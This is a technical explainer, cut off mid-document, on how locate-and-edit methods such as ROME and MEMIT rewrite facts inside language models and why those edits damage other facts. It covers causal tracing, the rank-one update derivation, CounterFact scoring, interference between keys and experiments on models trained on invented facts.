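# Side effects of editing facts in language models

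## How a fact is rewritten inside a language model

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model states about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. A company might want its model to name a new chief executive, or a researcher might want to find out where in the network the old name came from. Retraining a large model to change one answer is too expensive, so researchers have built methods that alter a small part of the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The edited model usually gives the new answer, but it may also give unintended answers to other questions, about the same subject or quite different ones. After enough edits, it may stop producing coherent text. Most research on these side effects assumes that the reader knows what an edit does to the weights.

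### The feed-forward block as a store

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, which is used in much of this work, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Both models are small and old by present standards.

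Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a feed-forward block to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block (called the "MLP" in many papers) processes each token separately. The hidden state after layer l is hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ, where aˡ is the attention output and mˡ is the feed-forward output. Because layers only add to the hidden state, a block in a middle layer can add information that attention uses many layers later.

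The feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its length according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second returns it to its original length. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading them as a store in which each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value that raises the probability of certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students study the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for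 every key, such as fragments about television series or military sentences ending in "base".

A layer combines many entries to produce its output, rather than retrieving each fact from its own entry. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 entries. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual entry.

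The editing methods use a coarser version of the same idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, W, alone as the store. The key is the whole vector k that enters W when the model reads a subject's name, and the value is the vector v = Wk that W returns. One matrix can hold many such pairs, at least approximately. The paper's method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adds one more pair. ROME is the standard example of locate-and-edit methods, which first pick the layers thought to hold a fact and then compute a direct change to their weights.

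### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Editors write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit might change the object from Paris to Rome.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, uses causal tracing to locate facts and choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing takes three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The clean run saves every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model loses the information about which building the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Paris" falls. The third kind of run keeps the noise but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that state carried something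 the answer depended on. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of which states affect the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise cut the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring states near the end of the prompt recovered much of this loss, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there. The new finding was that restoring a single state earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the subject, also helped, recovering 8.7 percentage points on average at layer 15. They then restored the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.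 There were exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was the first word of the name.

Researchers used averaged tracing results to choose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the centre of the feed-forward effect. Users do not repeat the tracing for each new fact. The default for GPT-J is layer 6, which is also based on averaged tracing results, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Some users skip the tracing altogether. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used a software library's preset layer. Researchers disagree about whether tracing finds the best layer to edit.

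ROME runs the model on text that ends in "The Eiffel Tower" and records the vector that enters the second matrix of layer 18 at the last token of the name. That vector varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over twenty short random prefixes to get the key, k∗. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall test score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The key k∗ identifies the subject but contains nothing about the relation, because the model computes it at the word "Tower", where attention cannot reach the later words "is located in". A question about the tower's height or architect would therefore produce much the same key at that layer.

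**Finding the value.** Next the editor needs an output vector that will make the model answer "Rome". ROME finds it by gradient descent, with all the weights frozen. It replaces the feed-forward output at the last subject token by a trial vector z, and adjusts z to lower the loss

L(z) = average of −log P(Rome | prefix + prompt) + D(z)

The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. D(z) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" before and after the substitution, and penalizes any z that would make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as something other than a tower. After at most twenty optimization steps, the resulting z is the new value, v∗.

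The penalty does not always work. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They called this essence drift, one of the earliest recorded side effects.

**Inserting the pair.** What remains is to change the matrix so that k∗ returns v∗ while the old pairs change as little as possible. Let the columns of K and V be the old keys and values. ROME minimizes ‖W′K − V‖ under the condition W′k∗ = v∗, and the solution is

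W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

W is the old second matrix and W′ the new one. v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the old keys, computed by multiplying each key by its own transpose and summing the results, without first subtracting the mean. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the directions that the keys commonly use, so the change depends mainly on what is unusual about the Eiffel Tower's key. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale of the change.

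The update follows from assuming that training has left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the condition on k∗ with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right gives the update. Applying W′ to the key confirms the result: W′k∗ = Wk∗ + Λ(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗) = Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗.

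This derivation assumes that W is a least-squares optimum and that K is known. Nobody knows whether the first assumption is true, and the real K is unavailable because training leaves no list of the facts it stored. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors, collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles and taking every token, not only names. A sample is enough because the overall scale of C cancels out of the formula, though a sample from other text would give a somewhat different edit.

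The added term is a column vector times a row vector (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025), so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit can therefore shift the layer's output only along one direction, Λ, and any other input whose key overlaps with k∗ gets part of the same shift. The whole procedure takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

The edited model also uses the new fact when it answers related questions. Asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it answered that it is "the symbol of Rome", and it placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. But the edit takes effect only when the prompt names the tower. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a prompt without the words "Eiffel Tower" gets the same answers as before the edit: a prompt about Rome leads to the Colosseum, and one about Paris still leads to the tower.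 This is consistent with the mechanism, because without the name the model never forms the key that retrieves the new value. The ROME paper acknowledges this limitation too, noting that the reverse statement needs a separate edit.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time. Applied repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well up to about ten facts but had begun to degrade by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts in one calculation and spreads the changes across several layers.

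In place of ROME's exact condition, MEMIT adds up squared errors over old and new pairs together and minimizes the total. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their intended values as the columns of M₁, the change to one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

R collects the gaps for all the new facts. C₀ is again the covariance of old keys, but it is now multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets the weight of the old pairs relative to the new. Here the scale does not cancel, so the person editing has to choose it. Requiring thousands of facts to satisfy a condition exactly would probably cause conflicts or severe damage, which is the reason *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives for relaxing it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two ways to preserve old pairs while memorizing new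 ones, exactly in ROME and approximately in MEMIT.

MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers to keep the change to any one layer small. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing pointed to. For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the hidden state that layer 8 would need at the last subject token to produce the new answer, then subtracts the current hidden state to get the missing difference. It then changes the layers in order, starting with layer 3, whose change should supply one sixth of that difference. Because this change alters everything above it, MEMIT runs the model again to measure what is still missing. The change to layer 4 should supply one fifth of that remainder, and the process continues up to layer 8, which has to supply all the rest.

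MEMIT's joint calculation is a form of batch editing. Sequential editing changes facts one at a time or in small groups, applying each change to the model produced by the previous one. Researchers call this lifelong editing when it is meant to continue indefinitely, as it would for a model that has to keep up with the news.

One alternative to locate-and-edit is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new fact, sometimes with a limit on how far any weight may move. Learned editors such as MEND train a second network to turn the training signal from a new fact into a weight change. External memories such as SERAC leave the model's weights unchanged, keep the edits in a separate list and use a classifier to decide whether one of them applies to the question.

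### How researchers score an edit

Four scores recur. Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of side effects, define the three oldest:

- Reliability, also called efficacy, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the share of reworded prompts that get the new answer too.
- Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts outside the edit whose answers stay as they were.

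*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) added a measure called portability, the share of questions about a new fact's logical consequences that the edited model answers consistently with that fact. These questions use another name for the subject, reverse the relation, or require one step of inference. In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), an edit that replaces the president of the United States should also change the model's answer about the president's party.

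Portability and locality are in tension. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower's country should change but its architect should not. Both facts have the same subject, so in ROME they share a key. Changes to other facts after an edit are called ripple effects, whether or not the edit logically requires them, and the unwanted ones are called spillover.

Most studies use one of two datasets. One of them, zsRE, is a set of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Each record also has a rewording of the question and an unrelated question drawn at random, and an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice. The random question is a weak test of locality. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after single edits by seven different methods.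 Meng and colleagues concluded that zsRE hardly detects damage, which is more likely to affect neighbouring subjects.

The CounterFact dataset tests whether an edit to one fact also changes related facts. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to be edited into the model, which initially gives it a low probability. One example is that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow rather than Ankara. A record normally includes two rewordings and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object, in this case other organizations based in Ankara. The edit succeeds if "Glasgow" becomes more probable than "Ankara" for Gazi University, and a neighbour passes if "Ankara" is still more probable than "Glasgow". A neighbour can therefore pass even if a third city is more probable than both. CounterFact also measures fluency, which drops when the generated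 text becomes repetitive, and consistency, which is how similar the text is to reference articles.

The two papers by Meng's group give CounterFact results for GPT-J after one edit and after 10,000. All figures are percentages.

| Edits | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unedited GPT-J | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| 1 | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
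| 1 | fine-tuning with a limit | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| 1 | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| 1 | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| 10,000 | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 | ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each column is hard to interpret without the others. MEND has the best specificity after 10,000 edits because it has almost no effect on the model at that scale. Three of ROME's scores are near 50, which is what guessing between two answers would give, and its consistency score falls from 29.4 to 3.3. Fine-tuning keeps its efficacy, but its fluency score drops from 622 to 294 and the text it produces is useless. MEMIT does best by far, but its specificity is still about ten points lower than the unedited model's. Even a single ROME edit lowers specificity by about four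 points.

Fifteen volunteers compared passages from edited copies of GPT-2 XL. They tended to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but less fluent. The automatic fluency score had shown almost no difference between the two methods.

### Two readings of the damage

There are two possible explanations for the unintended changes an edit causes. The first is that stored facts may be inseparable from the model's wider behaviour. If the model uses the same weights to recall the location of the Eiffel Tower, answer questions about France and write a plausible sentence about a tower, then no tool could change the location without affecting the rest. The second is that the editing tools are flawed. ROME and MEMIT rely on an idealized picture of one matrix, an estimated covariance and a key that ignores the relation. On this view, a better tool would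 do less harm.

There is plenty of evidence for either side, but it is hard to interpret. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on invented facts and edited them with ROME. The damage fell mostly on other facts about the same subject. When a few subjects had very many connections, as in the real world, editing those subjects did the most damage. This suggests that the model binds facts about a subject together, but an imprecise editing method could also produce the same pattern, because ROME's key represents only the subject.

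*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two leading editing methods failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing remained effective after 10,000. The paper derives a sequential rule that matches the batch solution at every step, and traces the older methods' failures to how their weight changes accumulate. If the same facts can be edited into the same model with or without collapse, then collapse depends at least in good part on the editing method. Avoiding collapse does not guarantee that related facts, such as a tower's architect, stay intact.

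The two readings make different predictions. If facts are bound to wider behaviour, damage should follow the edited fact's connections and occur whatever method makes the change, including ordinary training. If the tools are crude, damage should depend on the size, direction and number of the weight changes, and shrink as the methods improve. Each reading could be right about a different kind of damage. ROME's formula allows for both, because the editor chooses the layer, the key and the estimate of C, while the model's training determined how much the keys of different subjects overlap.

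## What the mathematics of one edit predicts

ROME changes a weight matrix so that one key returns a new value, but the same matrix also maps every other key to its value. The update formula determines how much the output for each of those keys changes, so we can calculate part of the spillover before querying the edited model.

### The change at every other key

Write r for the residual, v∗ − Wk∗. Multiplying ROME's update by any other key k gives

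(W′ − W)k = p(k∗, k) · r, with p(k∗, k) = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗

Here p is a single number for each key, and the edit adds the same vector r, scaled by p, to each key's output. At the edited key p is 1, so the whole residual r is added, as intended. At any other key, the output stays unchanged only if k∗ᵀC⁻¹k is zero. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this expression to explain why repeated editing fails, and called the unwanted change the interference term.

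To see what C does in two dimensions, let k∗ = (0.8, 0.6). If C is the identity matrix, the denominator is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and p is the ordinary dot product. Suppose instead that the old keys tend to have larger components in the first direction than in the second, so that C = diag(4, 1). Then C⁻¹k∗ = (0.2, 0.6) and the denominator is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

| Key k | p with C = identity | p with C = diag(4, 1) |
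|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), the edited key | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), common direction | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| (0, 1), rare direction | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| (0.95, −0.32) | 0.57 | 0.00 |

Weighting by C reduces the change in output for the common direction but increases it for the rare one, whose output now changes more than the edited key's. This happens because ROME minimizes the total squared change across the old keys. Four old keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) would give the matrix diag(4, 1). Over those five keys, the squared values of p sum to 2.92 for the unweighted update and 1.92 for the weighted one.

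Among matrices W′ that satisfy W′k∗ = v∗, the smallest possible total squared change at the old keys is ‖r‖² / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). This is greater than zero whenever C has an inverse, as Meng and colleagues assume. So if one matrix stores the facts and its old keys span the space, no formula can insert a new pair without changing the output for at least one old key. Lowering this minimum requires a different key, residual or layer.

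C does not protect other facts about the edited subject, because they share the subject's key. A question about the Eiffel Tower's architect has a p close to 1 and receives almost all of the residual r, so whether the model still gives the right architect depends on the direction of r.

Some overlap between keys is necessary, though. The subject's key varies a little with the text before it, and an edit generalizes to reworded prompts because p stays near 1 for those variants. If p were zero everywhere except at k∗, the edit would fail on most rewordings. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) notes that in linear memories generally, similar keys let a memory answer paraphrases but also cause crosstalk, the leakage of one stored value into the output for another key. Meng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood prompts for CounterFact with the same overlap in mind. They expected subjects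 that share a relation and an object to lie close together inside the model, and so to be more prone to what they called "bleedover".

### More facts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network with three neurons can give three features perpendicular directions, but to represent six it must use directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If a language model stores more facts than its keys have dimensions, some keys must overlap, so p cannot be zero for every pair.

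Abdulla and colleagues give a lower limit on the overlap. For any n keys of length one in d dimensions, however they were made, the squared dot products between a key and all the others add up to at least n/d − 1, on average over the keys. The table of all dot products between keys has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least n²/d. This sum equals the sum of all the squared dot products in the table, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by n gives the limit.

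Similarity of meaning can add more crosstalk than the shortage of dimensions does. Abdulla and colleagues simulated 4,096 keys in 1,024 dimensions, where the mean squared crosstalk must be at least 3 times the squared length of a stored value. It was 4.0 times that squared length for keys pointing in random directions and 17.3 times for keys grouped into 64 topics, a rough imitation of related facts. The stored value nearest to the memory's output was still the right one for 99.5 percent of the grouped keys.

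They also deleted single associations from a memory of 1,024, which is the reverse of an edit. With keys grouped by topic, the typical remaining output moved by 1.8 percent, and the output for the most similar key moved by 16.1 percent on average. No decoded answer changed, so interference can disturb the vectors without causing a wrong answer. This result may not carry over to language models, because this memory is a plain sum of key–value products and decodes by picking the nearest value from a list, while a language model passes the disturbed vector on to further layers.

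Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 128 facts from CounterFact that all the models completed correctly, recorded the key at the last token of each subject, and computed p for every pair of facts. In every layer of every model, p was nonzero for some pairs of different facts. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

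To compare models, Hu and colleagues used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size and was lower in later layers. They interpreted higher kurtosis as weaker superposition and concluded that larger models store facts in directions that are closer to perpendicular.

That conclusion is less secure than the measurements. Multiplying by C⁻¹ amounts to whitening the keys, or rescaling them so that the old keys vary equally in every direction. Whitening pushes most values of p towards zero. For a typical edited key, and other keys drawn from the same text as C, the average squared p is one divided by the number of dimensions, however the model stores its facts. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical key would get about 1 percent of the residual. Larger models have keys with more dimensions, so some of the trend with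 size could come from the calculation itself. Kurtosis also describes the shape of a distribution, not its width.

The tail matters more for side effects, since it contains the pairs for which an edit to one subject would noticeably affect the other. Hu and colleagues list the highest values in the first layer of four models. In GPT-J, seven pairs had a p of 1.00 and the next value was 0.13, while in GPT-2 Small the twentieth-highest value was 0.61. The seven pairs in GPT-J include Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues regard facts about such pairs as closely related, and infer that editing this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

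Spelling is a simpler explanation for many of these pairs. The key comes from the last token of the name, which in the first layer has taken in little information from the tokens before it, so names that end alike have similar keys. In GPT-2 Large, the keys for the Honda S2000 and Windows 2000 overlapped at 0.41, and those for the Honda CBX and Final Fantasy X at 0.37. Editors normally change later layers, so these pairs are a poor guide to the spillover of an ordinary edit. But they show that unrelated facts can have overlapping keys, so overlap alone is weak support for the view that facts are bound up with wider behaviour.

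The value of p for two facts can depend on which one is edited, because the denominator contains only the edited key. In GPT-2 Small, p was 0.94 for the effect of an edit to Mac OS X 10.1 on Windows 8.1, and 0.82 for the reverse. When edits follow one another, each adds interference to every key that overlaps with the edited key.

### Interference between new facts

In a MEMIT batch, the new keys overlap with each other as well as with the old ones. If new fact i has key kᵢ and residual rᵢ, the ideal change Δ would satisfy Δkᵢ = rᵢ for every i. MEMIT's formula gives instead

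Δkᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ rⱼ, with βᵢⱼ = kⱼᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹kᵢ

Each fact receives a mixture of all the residuals. If the keys of two facts overlap, each fact receives part of the other's residual. This does little harm when the residuals point in the same direction, and more when they differ.

In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) call the mismatch "embedding misalignment". For each fact, they compute the cosine similarity between its key and every other new key, and do the same for the residuals. The misalignment score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities. They prove an upper bound on the error Δkᵢ − rᵢ that rises with this score.

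The proof assumes that the update does not affect the old keys, so it leaves out their term, C₀. This matters because without C₀, a batch with fewer facts than dimensions and linearly independent keys has an exact solution with no mixing. The bound also includes the term |βᵢᵢ|‖rᵢ‖, which is about as large as the residual when the edit works well, so a low misalignment score does not guarantee a small error.

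The experiments give the idea more support. Dai and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 200, 500 and 1,000 CounterFact facts into two 7-billion-parameter models. In Llama 2, accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with the smallest batch to 86.8 percent with the largest, while the total misalignment score rose from 79 to 554. Much of that rise comes from summing over more facts, but the score per fact also rose, from about 0.40 to 0.55. In the DeepSeek model, the total rose by a similar amount, from 68 to 562, but accuracy fell only from 99.5 to 97.8 percent, so misalignment alone cannot determine how many edits fail.

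Comparing facts within one model gives stronger evidence. After 200 edits to Llama 2, Dai and colleagues put 50 tokens of other text before each prompt, and overall accuracy fell to 77.4 percent. Accuracy was 90 percent for the ten facts with the lowest misalignment and 45 percent for the ten with the highest. The groups are small, but the DeepSeek model showed a similar gap.

EAMET chooses the residuals so that the similarities between them match the similarities between their keys. It kept about 90 percent of edits effective when 10,000 facts were edited. The trained model determines how much the keys overlap, but much of the interference between new facts evidently comes from how the editor chooses the residuals. Aligning the residuals in this way does not remove the interference with old facts.

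### Directions with a weak signal

The interference formula measures change in absolute terms. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compare the change with how much a layer's output normally varies in the same direction. They run n texts through the model, subtract the mean from the layer's outputs, and place the results in the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions. Each direction u has a singular value σ, and the typical size of the model's own signal along it is σ/√n. If an edit moves the output by c along u, the relative change is

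R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n·|c|/σ

When R is greater than 1, the change exceeds the native signal. The same c produces a larger R in a weaker direction.

In the layer that ROME edits, the interference formula gives the c in this theory as p(k∗, k) times the component of r along u. A large relative change therefore needs some overlap between the keys and a residual that has a component along a weak direction. ROME's search for v∗ does not constrain the residual to avoid such directions.

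Ren and colleagues assume that the model's outputs vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others, which they call dimensional collapse. They also assume that one edit changes the output so little that a linear approximation describes the effect, and that the directions stay roughly the same after the edit.

To test the first assumption, they ran 100,000 prompts from web text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layer outputs have 4,096 dimensions. In the table, effective rank estimates how many directions carry an appreciable signal.

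| Layer | Effective rank | Largest σ | Smallest σ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,249 | 194 | 0.0000034 | 57 million |
| 10 | 3,099 | 303 | 0.0000076 | 40 million |
| 15 | 3,177 | 505 | 0.00012 | 4 million |
| 20 | 3,258 | 538 | 0.0000072 | 75 million |
| 25 | 3,260 | 619 | 0.0000095 | 65 million |
| 30 | 2,066 | 4,922 | 0.000039 | 128 million |
| 31 | 1,023 | 13,003 | 0.0031 | 4 million |

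In layer 5, a change of 0.0001 would give an R of about 9,400 along the weakest direction but only 0.00016 along the strongest.

The effective rank stays above 75 percent of the full dimension until near the end of the model, so "collapse" is too strong a word for most of these layers. The extreme ratios depend on the smallest singular value. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven decimal digits, so a signal tens of millions of times weaker than the strongest may be partly rounding error.

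After one ROME edit, R exceeded 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions of layer 5. Its mean across all 4,096 was 339, but nearly all of that came from a single direction, where R was 1.38 million (1.38 million / 4,096 ≈ 337).

The measurements for the second assumption are also doubtful. At layer 30, the mean size of the change after one edit was 9.00 each for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a method that confines its update to directions chosen to preserve existing knowledge. At layer 31 it was between 0.03 and 0.53. Three different update rules are unlikely to agree so closely, or to cause a large change that almost disappears one layer later. Something besides the edits, perhaps a difference in how the states were recorded, probably contributed to these numbers and inflated R. The assumption is also a poor fit for parts of T5-3B, an older model with a separate encoder and decoder, where the mean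 change in one layer reached 3,760.

To test the third assumption, that the directions stay fixed, Ren and colleagues compared them before and after editing, with a score of 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for perpendicular directions. At layer 30 of the Llama model, the ten strongest directions scored 0.999 after one ROME edit, but the 2,000 strongest scored 0.002. With AlphaEdit, the 2,000 strongest scored 0.003 after the first edit and 0.940 after the second. A low score need not mean damage, because a tiny disturbance can reorder directions whose singular values are almost equal. Still, the assumption becomes unreliable well before the weakest directions are reached. Ren and colleagues call it an idealization and expect real damage to be worse once the directions drift.

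Even if all three assumptions held, a large R would not imply a wrong answer. Later layers receive the absolute change c, and its effect on the answer is, to a first approximation, c multiplied by those layers' sensitivity to the direction u. R does not measure that sensitivity. If the model hardly uses a weak direction, even a change thousands of times larger than the native signal could be harmless. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat a large R as a structural risk and do not assume that weak directions carry meaning.

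Their evidence that R is linked to behaviour is rank correlations computed over successive stages of sequential editing. The correlation between the median R and reliability was −0.86 for ROME, −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.20 for AlphaEdit, the last of which is not significantly different from zero. But further edits raise R and usually lower the scores, so the two would be correlated even if R itself did no harm. A better test would compare single edits of equal size that differ only in how much of the change falls in weak directions.

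## Experiments on small models trained on invented facts

The interference formula predicts how far a layer's output moves, but not whether the answer changes or should change. Those questions are hard to settle with an ordinary language model, because nobody has a full list of the facts in its training text or of the rules that connect them. Some researchers therefore invent a world, write out its facts and train a small model only on them. After an edit, they can check every fact, and they know which rules the facts were built to follow. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, describe this as giving up realism for precise measurement.

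### Knowledge arranged in rings

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, arranged the same 2,048 entities on three rings, each in an independent random order. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to those one, two, three or four places away in either direction, for 24 relations in all. The training text consists of walks from entity to entity, written as alternating entities and relations, except that some steps chain two relations. The model is a two-layer transformer, and each entity or relation is a single token.

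Nishi and colleagues tested three abilities. Direct recall is stating facts from the training text. Logical inference is working out reversed facts that the text left out. For example, if B is one place clockwise from A, then A is one place anticlockwise from B. Compositional inference is combining pairs of relations that never appeared together in training. Before any edit, the model scored 94 to 99 percent on the first two tests, depending on the ring, and 79 to 94 percent on the third, so it had learned more than a list of facts. When Nishi and colleagues projected its internal states into a few dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

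They then used ROME to change single facts. The distance of an edit is the number of places on the ring between the old answer and the new one. The edited ring's other relations still imply the old answer, so it is unclear what should follow from the edit on that ring. The other two rings are independent of it, so every fact on them should stay the same. The table gives the average change in direct recall, in percentage points, on an unrelated ring that the editing method had not used to determine what to preserve. PMET is another locate-and-edit method.

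| Method | Correcting an error | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

Accuracy on logical inference fell by almost the same amounts as on direct recall. Accuracy on compositional inference fell more. After a ROME edit at distance 3, only about 6 percent of the answers on the unrelated ring were still right. Even correcting a fact the model had learned wrongly made the model worse overall.

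The results support both readings of the damage. All four methods edited the same model, yet correcting an error caused a loss of 22 points with ROME and 2 with PMET, so most of that loss came from the editing method. The loss from moving an answer by two places shrank much less, from 67 points to 43. All four methods belong to the same family, so the experiment cannot show whether a different kind of edit would have avoided the remaining loss.

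The explanation that Nishi and colleagues propose is geometric. The model places related entities on a shape, here a ring, and uses that shape to work out facts it has never seen. To insert a new fact, the editor bends the shape, and everything else that depends on it suffers. They call this representation shattering, and measure it with

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

where D holds the distances between the internal vectors of every pair of entities before the edit, and D′ holds them afterwards. On the unrelated ring, R averaged 1.8 for ROME edits at distance 1, 21.9 at distance 2 and 28.7 at distance 4. Among edits that corrected errors, differences in R accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy.

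R is only a rough measure of how broken the ring is, though. If an edit tripled every distance, R would be 2 but the ring would still be perfect. This may be why R was already about 1.8 at distance 1, where the model lost hardly any accuracy. The same R also doesn't correspond to the same loss of accuracy for every method. At distance 2, R was 21.9 for ROME and 6.1 for PMET, but their losses in accuracy were much closer.

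The effect of distance may also have a simpler cause. In these experiments, the search for the new value could run for up to 500 steps, stopping once the answer changed, whereas ROME normally takes at most twenty. A more distant answer probably needs a larger residual, and by the interference formula, a larger residual moves the output further for every overlapping key. Comparing edits of equal size at different distances would separate the two explanations. Nishi and colleagues consider their evidence for a causal link compelling but do not claim a formal proof.

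They also looked for the effect in models trained on ordinary text, using the months of the year, which lie on a ring inside Llama 3 8B Instruct. The correct completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September. They used MEMIT to make the answer one, two or three months too early, with 36 edits per model in batches of four. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted, and the score on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of a standard multiple-choice test, gradually fell. The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, a model without attention, though they could not run the benchmark on it. The fall on MMLU-Redux is better evidence of unwanted damage than the distortion of the ring, some of which is to be expected because the edits were about the order of the months.

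A test on GPT-2 XL gave a much weaker result. Nishi and colleagues used ROME to change which country the model placed each of 25 European cities in, choosing either the country nearest to the city in the model's internal space or the one furthest away. Edits to the furthest country caused about 15 percent more distortion on average than edits to the nearest.

### Facts that share a subject

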